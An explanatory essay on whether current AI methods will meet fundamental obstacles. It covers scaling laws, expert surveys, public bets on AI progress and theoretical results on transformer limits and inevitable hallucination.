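# Will AI progress meet fundamental obstacles, and how can an outsider judge the doubts?

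## How current AI is built and why its progress might stop

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have more than once relied on a method for years and then met a fundamental obstacle. A fundamental obstacle is a problem that more work on the same method cannot solve, so researchers have to replace the method or give up the goal. The current approach is to train large neural networks on huge amounts of data and then improve them with reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all come from this approach, and people have been predicting its end for most of the time it has existed.

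In November 2026 experts still disagreed about whether AI progress might stop. On 10 November a panel convened by Stanford University concluded that scaling (improving models with more computing power, data and parameters) was running short of fresh data and cost too much, as Constantin reported in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). On 20 November news broke that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that many people considered it the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics. On 22 November Raschka (2026) argued in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, using newly published OpenAI figures, that the most basic stage of training was still delivering gains.

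These positions conflict less than they appear to in headlines, because people use "limit" to mean several different things. Knowing where AI progress has come from helps distinguish these meanings.

### Four sources of progress

Pretraining comes first. The model works through a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. In Raschka's example, "I really like chocolate", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" after the first three words. The error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0 for 1. The average error over all tokens is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

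*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, showed how much pretraining alone can matter. It compared two models that used the same amount of computing power. The older model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests, so dividing the same computing power better between parameters and training data helped more than having a larger model.

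A pretrained model can continue any text, but that alone does not make it good at answering questions. The next stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model by trial and reward. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the things this stage teaches. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was trained with a simple version of this method. For each problem, the model produces a group of answers, fixed rules score them (for example, by checking the final number), and training makes the better answers more likely. This requires no hand-labeled reasoning and no second model to judge it. Within a month of its release, DeepSeek-R1 had briefly matched the best American model in a popular ranking by human votes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

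Another factor is inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. Each extra token requires another pass through the network, and later steps can use or correct earlier ones. Google's Gemini Deep Think, which is built to spend longer on hard questions, scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. The best AI result the year before was 28 points, enough for silver. The seven-point gain came from better training as well as longer thinking time.

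The last source is agents, which are models that act through tools. A program called a harness lets the model repeatedly run a command, read the result and choose the next step. OSWorld is a benchmark that scores agents on a fixed set of ordinary computer tasks across several operating systems. Stanford HAI reported that agents' accuracy on it rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. Agents have since taken on much larger jobs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

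According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing the other methods as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, a real end to gains from pretraining would sooner or later leave the other methods with little new to draw on.

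It might be much later, though. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. So developers can get much more out of a given level of pretraining than they first do, but nobody has established how much more.

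### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or computing power. The version that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every word another person will write. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. A and B set how large these errors are to begin with, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants, none of which follows from theory, by fitting the formula to the results of more than 400 trained models.

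Take an exponent a of 0.35, as an illustration. Ten times more parameters divides the parameter term by 10^0.35, or about 2.24, which leaves about 45% of it. Suppose the term starts at 0.40:

| Parameters | Parameter term | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0.40 | – |
| 10 × N | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 100 × N | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 × N | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each row uses ten times as many parameters as the row above and yields less than half the gain. Halving the term takes about 7.2 times as many parameters, and halving it again takes another 7.2 times as many. A developer who adds the same number of parameters every year will therefore make less progress each year. To cut the term by the same percentage each year, the developer has to multiply the number of parameters by a constant factor.

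Reducing error takes more computing than the table suggests. Enlarging the model alone doesn't reduce the data term, which soon makes up most of the avoidable error. This was roughly Gopher's problem. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase parameters and data in about equal proportion. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times more parameters and data require a hundred times more computing. Reaching the bottom row of the table, with data increased to match, would require a million times more.

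Developers have managed such multiplication so far because spending has grown, chips have improved and algorithms have come to need less computing for the same result. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these factors compound to about a tenfold increase a year. They leave open how much ability this increase will produce. Exponential growth in computing leads to only steady progress if each equal step in ability requires multiplying the computing, but to exponential progress if ability grows in proportion to computing. The formula can't be used to tell which is true, because L measures only prediction error.

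The formula is also less informative about its floor, E, than it looks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the paper that made such formulas famous, used power laws without E. Its exponent for parameters was about 0.076, according to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), and at that rate ten times more parameters leaves 84% of the loss. Over a limited range, a curve with a small exponent and no floor can look much like a curve with a larger exponent and a floor. The two differ clearly only at scales where nobody has trained a model yet. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself counts the unknown floor among the weaknesses of loss as a measure.

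A model whose loss was close to E would predict text about as well as anything can, but it could still become more useful, partly because the average loss barely reflects the few tokens that matter most. Suppose a written solution has 1,000 tokens, of which 995 are routine and five carry the argument. If the model's probability for each of those five rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the average loss falls by only 0.011, but the chance of getting all five right rises from one in 100,000 to 59%. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, half a year's seemingly negligible fall in loss could, in a case like this one, separate a model that almost never solves the problem from one that usually does.

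The other reason is that E applies only to predicting existing text. The formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct answer whether or not a person would have written it that way. It also doesn't cover an agent running its own program and reading the error message, which gives it information that was never in the training text.

### Three meanings of "hitting a wall"

When someone says that AI is hitting a wall, they may mean that no method could improve it further. This would be an absolute limit. E is an absolute limit for the narrow task of predicting a given body of text, because no future invention will get below it.

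A weaker claim is that the present method is exhausted and researchers must replace it. In the formula, this would happen if the supply of text ran out, because D would stop growing and the data term would stay the same however large the model became. Showing the model the same text again helps for a while, but the benefit falls quickly. Another method might still solve the problem. Absolute limits and exhausted methods both count as fundamental obstacles.

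The third possibility is that the curve keeps falling but the next step costs more than anyone will pay. Cheaper chips or a more efficient algorithm can remove this obstacle, so it is not fundamental. It can still halt progress for years, and to an outsider the halt may look the same as exhaustion.

The Stanford panel complained that a method that relies on data is exhausted and that costs are high. It expected the next phase to come from smarter algorithms and longer reasoning, so it was not claiming an absolute limit. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute any of these views. In his post, Raschka does disagree with the panel about whether scaling up pretraining is still worthwhile.

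A field can keep advancing after one of its methods stops producing gains, because its goal does not depend on that method. OpenAI's record is close to an example. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz examined the losses OpenAI had published for its models. He found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, he attributes OpenAI's progress in that time almost entirely to later training and to reasoning. On these figures, a sceptic who said in 2024 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled would have been more or less right, but badly wrong to conclude that the models would stop improving.

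The method was still working. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and Cotra and Denain estimate that the pace since February 2026 has been about seven times that of the preceding years.

The figures deserve some caution because they come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so a curve that isn't corrected for this could hide some real progress in the flat years. The change doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, because both models came after it. That comparison also supports the conclusion that ability rose a long way while pretraining loss stayed flat.

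The switch was relatively easy because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, which let developers build on their existing work with much the same chips and staff. A field would have a harder time if its next method couldn't use the last one's results, or if it had no next method in view.

The second case is relevant to the current approach as a whole, which includes reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools. Their success in 2024 and 2025 shows that the approach survived a stall in one of its components. Genewein and colleagues consider it equally possible that progress will continue without major blockers until at least the end of the decade or that the approach will reach its natural limits by then. If all four sources of progress stopped producing gains at the same time, further progress would have to come from a method that is now marginal or that nobody has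 thought of.

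## Stating a doubt so that it could be proved wrong

A person who says that AI is hitting a wall may have in mind an absolute limit, an exhausted method or a step that costs too much. Until the speaker picks one, nobody can check the claim, and even then it usually lacks a date and a measure. So before asking whether a doubter is right, it helps to write the doubt out in full:

- What will stop, or never happen?
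- At what level, on a measure that other people can look up?
- By when?
- How confident is the speaker, ideally as a percentage?
- Which observation would show that the claim was wrong?

Suppose a sceptic thinks that AI agents will soon stop getting better at long jobs. A convenient measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The sceptic could claim, with 70% confidence, that the best model's time horizon on software tasks, at a 50% success rate, will not double between January 2027 and January 2029. A published measurement showing that it had doubled would refute this. A vaguer claim, such as "agents are running out of steam", can't be refuted by any measurement, because its defender can always reply that the slowdown is about to begin. Stating the confidence level also makes it clear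 that a single miss doesn't show bad judgement, since someone who is 70% sure expects to be wrong three times in ten.

The last question on the list matters even when there is a date and a measure, as a forecaster found in 2026. In January she predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved a run of theorems, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed. But when she scored it, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

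### A possibility with no date

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural-network research, told The Guardian that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". He meant an unforeseen difficulty that researchers don't solve quickly. Landymore built the story *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* around the remark.

Bengio named no measure and no date, so ten years of uninterrupted progress would not contradict him. Later in the same story, he calls stalling "a minority scenario" and unlikely, and says that continued progress is more likely. Quoting only his first remark would wrongly suggest that he expects a stall. An outsider can conclude that a leading expert puts the chance of a stall below one half, over a period he didn't specify.

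### What the AAAI survey asked

The most quoted figure for expert doubt comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed researchers for a study of 17 topics, published in March 2025. It asked them how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most or all intellectual work. Seventy-six percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

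The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55% chose reasoning, while 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. The 76% is therefore probably a share of some smaller group, although news stories usually report it as a share of all 475.

One such story was Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. The writer narrowed "current AI approaches" to large language models and reported that most respondents thought technology companies had reached a dead end. Later, the article says that progress in AI is not dead and points to reasoning models as a way forward. It also reports some respondents' view that technical bottlenecks had kept OpenAI from ever releasing GPT-5, which came out that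 summer.

A respondent could tick "very unlikely" and still expect AI to improve quickly for decades. Models might get much better without matching people at everything, or a different method might reach AGI. Many respondents seem to have had another method in mind, since 61.8% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic.

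Even people who build these systems share the doubt. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe a fairly broad consensus that today's pretraining, later training and tools are not enough for AGI. But they expect researchers to add what is missing, such as the ability to keep learning after training, and most of their paper is about how AI might then advance far beyond human level. The 76% would be consistent with their view.

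As a prediction, the survey result has a scale of confidence but no date, and it doesn't specify how much of the newer training counts as "scaling up". If a developer reached AGI in 2030 with a larger model, much more reinforcement learning and a new kind of memory, both sides could claim to be right.

### Gary Marcus's claims

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics of the current approach, has made both very loose claims and very exact ones. His most famous essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), opens with a failed forecast from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years.

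Marcus later reprinted the two paragraphs he considered central, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). In one he argued that scaling had improved the prediction of words, which is not the same as "genuine comprehension". In the other he argued that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, and might not hold forever. Both claims are technical, and neither has a date. Another fifty years of scaling would not disprove the second.

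The title was bolder than the text. Its ordinary meaning is that deep learning was reaching its limit in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and that was wrong. Critics mostly responded to the title. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. In Leah Hoffmann's interview *'Not on the Best Path'*, Marcus says the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. This narrower claim has held up better, as the flat stretch in OpenAI's pretraining after GPT-4 suggests. But someone who expects rapid progress could also accept it.

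One technical claim in his 2025 article comes much closer to being testable. He wrote that reasoning models excel in mathematics and coding because developers can produce unlimited verified answers there, and that the method would probably not work well on open-ended real-world problems. An outsider could check this by comparing progress on the two kinds of task over the following years.

Since August 2023 Marcus has also made financial claims. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, written on 13 November, Marcus (2026) says that his warnings are coming true. He argues that companies using similar methods on similar data have no lasting lead over one another, so prices fall and profits remain elusive. He notes that Nvidia's shares had dropped 29% in six months and that those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had dropped 54%. He concedes that high valuations lasted much longer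 than he expected. In February 2025 he told readers to expect a major correction, "possibly soon". Twenty-one months later he thought the end might be near but added that he could be wrong again.

Reliability links the two sets of claims. Marcus argues that models still make things up and follow instructions poorly, that customers therefore earn little from them, and that AI companies can't recover their costs. Each step in this argument could fail separately. Customers may earn little because they are slow to reorganise their work, and a company can lose money on an excellent product if its rivals sell one as good. Falling prices are partly a sign of technical progress. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to thirteenfold a year, through better chips and algorithms as well as competition. A crash would affect AI progress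 mainly by cutting off the money for larger models.

To test a financial doubt, someone has to define a crash, which is difficult. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) define it by revenue thresholds for three companies. The thresholds include annual revenue below $400 million for Anthropic and quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion for Nvidia, at any time up to the end of 2026. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, while his opponent, who expects no large crash, put it at about 4%. Under their terms, the falls in share prices that Gary Marcus describes would not count as a crash.

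### A bet on ten tasks

Months after the 2022 essay, Marcus offered a much more exact test. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to a bet on whether AGI would exist by 2029, for which AI had to meet three of five conditions. Even this left room for argument. Manifold hosted a prediction market on Marcus's claims for 2029, *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. Its creator planned to settle it by "general consensus" and declined to bet because that was not well defined.

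Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a later version of Marcus's bet. They published the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

They would expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel beyond its literal text, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. The remaining four would challenge even the most gifted people: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs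 into a form that a computer can check.

The rules do the most to make the doubt testable. The tasks can't be split among ten separate systems, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, for instance $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no company has tried. After a mathematician objected to the proof task, the two narrowed it to 20 papers from different fields that rely only on results already in computer-checked libraries, and the AI has to get all 20 right. "Pulitzer-calibre" can't be measured this way, so a panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide.

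The stakes also indicate how confident Brundage is. He risks $20,000 to win $2,000, all of it for charity, which makes sense only if he is more than 91% sure of winning (20,000 divided by 22,000). Marcus's side of the bet makes sense at any chance above about 9%, so readers can infer little about his beliefs from the odds, and a note in the terms warns them not to guess. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

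The bet is still open, with almost 13 months to run, and judging may take months more. AI has since made much progress on some of the harder tasks. Genewein and colleagues list, among the results of 2026, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a batch of several hundred mathematical manuscripts, many in computer-checkable form. The proof task now looks within reach, although it requires the AI to translate other people's papers rather than its own. The agent that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language handled fifty times as much code as the coding task requires, but it had a finished program to follow, whereas the bet allows only a description or a conversation with a non-expert.

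Brundage could lose even if progress is very fast. If AI manages all seven other tasks, he still needs it to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. A win for Marcus would show that AI had not become as general by the end of 2027 as Brundage expected, but it would be poor evidence that progress had stopped.

### Optimists' claims

Confident predictions of success often fail the same checklist. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, announced that "The Game is Over" and that only scale mattered now, without saying what result would prove him wrong. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that AGI had already arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that his interviewer had defined AGI as AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang accepted this unusual definition, then hedged on whether the company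 would have to last.

A prediction needs a clearly defined event as well as a date if it is to be proved wrong. Elon Musk guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*, describes an investor's offer to raise the stakes against Musk to $10 million. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such forecasts, rates Musk's guess "Mostly false" and remarks that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. Aidan McLau's forecast was easier to judge because it named a specific event, along with the year and his confidence. He gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and the review rates this simply "False".

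Optimists can do better than this when money is at stake. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person that AI would bring explosive economic growth. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the optimists win if real US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from recession would not count. The bettors named the official data series, agreed that only humans count as population, and decided which revision of the figures to use if growth falls between 14.5% and 15.5%. At odds of four to one, the optimists need to believe that their chance of winning is above 20%, while their opponents need to believe that it is lower.

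### Five kinds of doubt

How to test a doubt depends on the reason given for it. Some doubts rest on a limit in principle, meaning a proof or a law of physics that rules something out. An outsider can test such a doubt by checking whether real systems satisfy the proof's assumptions and whether anyone needs what it rules out. No computer will ever play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games, but programs beat every human player without it.

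Other doubts are about running out of inputs, such as data, computing power, money or ideas. An outsider can assess them by calculating how fast demand and supply are growing and by looking for substitutes. Marcus's financial claims are doubts of this kind.

An observed failure is an experiment that other people can repeat, preferably with the newest model and with tools allowed. In the interview, Marcus gives the example of the river-crossing puzzle, which models answered with absurd extra steps.

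A doubter may also argue, as Marcus does about comprehension, that the current approach lacks an essential ability. To make the claim testable, the doubter has to name in advance a task that no system could do without that ability. Marcus proposed such a test in 2014, in which an AI would watch a film and explain why the characters act as they do. It became the first task in his bet with Brundage.

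A claim that progress is slowing needs a series of measurements long enough to show a change of pace, on a scale where scores can still rise.

People often mix these kinds of doubt. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI study, told Live Science that gains since GPT-4 had been incremental and expensive, which is a claim about a trend and money. He also said that the circuits inside current models are a poor way to represent concepts, which is a claim about a missing ability. New benchmark results could refute his claim about gains without refuting his claim about circuits.

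Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that might slow or halt AI's progress from human level to far beyond it, along with forces that might offset each one. Most of these frictions could also apply before AI reaches human level. The last column sorts them into the five kinds.

| Friction | What might go wrong | What might offset it | Kind of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good training data grows too slowly | Synthetic data, simulations, learning by interaction | Exhausted input |
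| Economic and natural resources | Money, chips or energy can't keep up | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction | Exhausted input |
| Research gets harder | Each advance takes more effort | AI that does research | Exhausted input |
| Neural approach insufficient | Large pretrained networks can't reach AGI, even with additions | Further additions, or a new approach | Missing ability |
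| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, learning from raw data | Missing ability |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can score superhuman work fast enough to train on it | AI that builds and marks tests | Exhausted input, in part |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits on AI | Economic and military competition | None of the five |

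Deliberate slowdown doesn't fit on the list because it would be a decision, and an outsider would have to judge it by following politics. The list also omits observed failures and slowing trends because they are symptoms that several of these frictions could produce.

Genewein and colleagues attach no probabilities to the seven possible obstacles, and leave open whether each would stop progress for years or only slow it. A sceptic who cites one therefore still has to state a capability level, a date and a degree of confidence. The data wall comes closest to having a date, since they mention an estimate that suitable training text could run out within this decade.

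## Testing proofs that AI has limits in principle

Some doubters argue that mathematics has already settled the matter. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, maintain that AGI is mathematically impossible, because no model can capture the behaviour of a system as complex as a human being. Few outsiders can check a proof on such a subject, and even a correct proof may be about something other than its headline suggests. But every theorem starts from definitions and assumptions, and these are often easier to follow than the proof. Four questions help an outsider to check them:

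- Does the theorem describe the system people use? A proof about a bare neural network may no longer apply once the network can take notes, run a program or search the web.
- Does it concern the worst case or typical cases? Among Sudoku puzzles of unlimited size there are some that, as far as anyone knows, no computer could solve in a reasonable time. A phone still solves the one in the newspaper instantly.
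- Does it demand exact success? Some theorems count a system as a failure if it gives one wrong answer among infinitely many.
- Would it also rule out human intelligence? An argument that applies equally to people can't show that machines will fall short of them.

### Transformers that answer in one pass

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process all the tokens of their input in parallel, one layer after another. Developers fix the number of layers in advance, so a longer input gets more parallel computation but no more consecutive steps.

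Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that this restricts a transformer, in a single pass, to solving problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input, when each part of the circuit only checks whether enough of its inputs are switched on.

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a long list gives instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction is a permutation, such as "swap the first two" or "move the last one to the front". Starting from ABCDE, these two instructions produce BACDE and then EBACD. In the opposite order they produce AEBCD, so it isn't enough to count how often each instruction occurs. Working out the final order with a pencil would be tedious but easy, because the row has only 120 possible orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) and each instruction requires one small update.

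A one-pass transformer probably can't compose a list of permutations of five objects once the list is long enough. This task is as hard as simulating any machine with a fixed number of internal states, which most theorists believe lies outside TC⁰. Nobody has proved that, so the limit depends on a conjecture.

"Long enough" can be very long, though. A network could merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, halving the list each round. A list of 1,000 instructions would shrink to one in ten rounds, and doubling the list would add only one round. If a network with 100 layers needed four layers for each round, it could handle about 33 million instructions. Training might never find this solution, but the theorem doesn't exclude it. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results apply to sufficiently large inputs and mainly to exact solutions.

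Writing down intermediate steps changes the situation completely. The model writes BACDE, reads it back together with the next instruction, writes EBACD, and continues to the end of the list. Each update is easy enough for a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps:

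| Written steps for an input of length n | If n is 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Slightly more, but probably not route-finding in a network of one-way streets |
| About n | About 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the permutation task |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | With all such powers allowed, exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n |

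The gains in the last two rows require a slightly modified transformer. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that written steps let a model with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision solve inherently serial problems. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that the very long chains in the last row would often be impractical with a large model.

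The limit is a fundamental obstacle for a transformer that must answer immediately, because more parameters won't remove it. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) found that more precise arithmetic won't remove it either, even at levels of precision far beyond practical use. But the theorem doesn't apply to reasoning models, which read their own earlier output. The proof showed that transformers lacked a way to take more steps in sequence. People need this too, since hardly anyone could give the final order of the five objects after a glance at a long list. The 2022 paper explicitly excluded reasoning models from its setup, but it also suggested that the limit might be an inherent weakness of scaling. An outsider who read only that suggestion could have taken transformers for a dead end.

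### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that no model can avoid this completely, under a particular definition. They treat a model as a procedure that returns an answer to every possible question, and the truth as another procedure that returns the one right answer to each. A model hallucinates if its answer differs from the truth on even one question.

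Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. It starts by numbering the models and the questions and writing each model's answers in a row. Here is a small version:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
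| Constructed truth | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the answers in bold, so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. The same method works for an endless list that includes every existing language model. With a small change, it makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

Xu and colleagues construct the "truth" in the bottom row to contradict the models' own answers, not from facts about sharks or birthdays. The theorem therefore shows that every model would get some possible set of truths wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model is wrong about the actual world. The theorem also applies to a pocket calculator that adds correctly, because someone could define a "truth" that differs from its answers. If human thinking is a computable process, the theorem applies to people as well.

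Being wrong infinitely often can also be harmless. If a model were right on every question shorter than a million words and wrong on every longer one, no user would notice. One reply makes this point in its title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

Xu and colleagues accept two important exceptions. Their formal definition counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, but they concede in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also state that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets outside information from a database or a search engine, as popular chatbots already did. They advise against letting unaided models make safety-critical decisions. The advice is sensible, but the better reason for it is how often models make mistakes, which can't be worked out from the theorem.

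Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, do derive an error rate. They consider base models, which have been through pretraining but no later training. Their starting point is that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. They turn this into an inequality:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

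The misjudgement rate is how often the model, used as a judge, mistakes a valid statement for an error or an error for a valid statement. The ratio of valid to wrong answers is tiny for a question such as someone's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards good calibration, because misplaced confidence increases the loss.

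Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. Suppose that 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts seen once to estimate the share not yet seen. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many of the species on her list only once has probably missed many others. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. With 100 million training examples, their exact formula gives a minimum of about 18%, minus any miscalibration.

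A theorem's significance also depends on how it defines an error. According to *Innovation* (2026), Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of this theory defined a fact as any statement found in the kind of documents used in training. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it writes a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version can apply to actual falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues argue that not every language model must hallucinate. Their example combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to any question that neither can answer. It makes no errors if the database is correct. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone can check the example without trusting them.

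Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate after further training because of how developers score them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model that is 10% sure of an answer scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". The researchers propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one earns one, and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing then raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% sure.

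But a cautious model misses some useful answers. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. People face much the same choice between risking a mistake and saying nothing. The limit is real, but much weaker than the claim that AI will always make things up.

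### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) directly address AGI. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect examples of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited size that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than random choice would, and her method doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.

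They argue that no method can find it in a feasible amount of time once the situations are complex. Their proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another problem already known to be hard. The hard problem is an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives pairs of inputs and outputs, and is promised that either some small, efficient program predicts every output or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve a large family of famous problems that most experts think have no fast solution.

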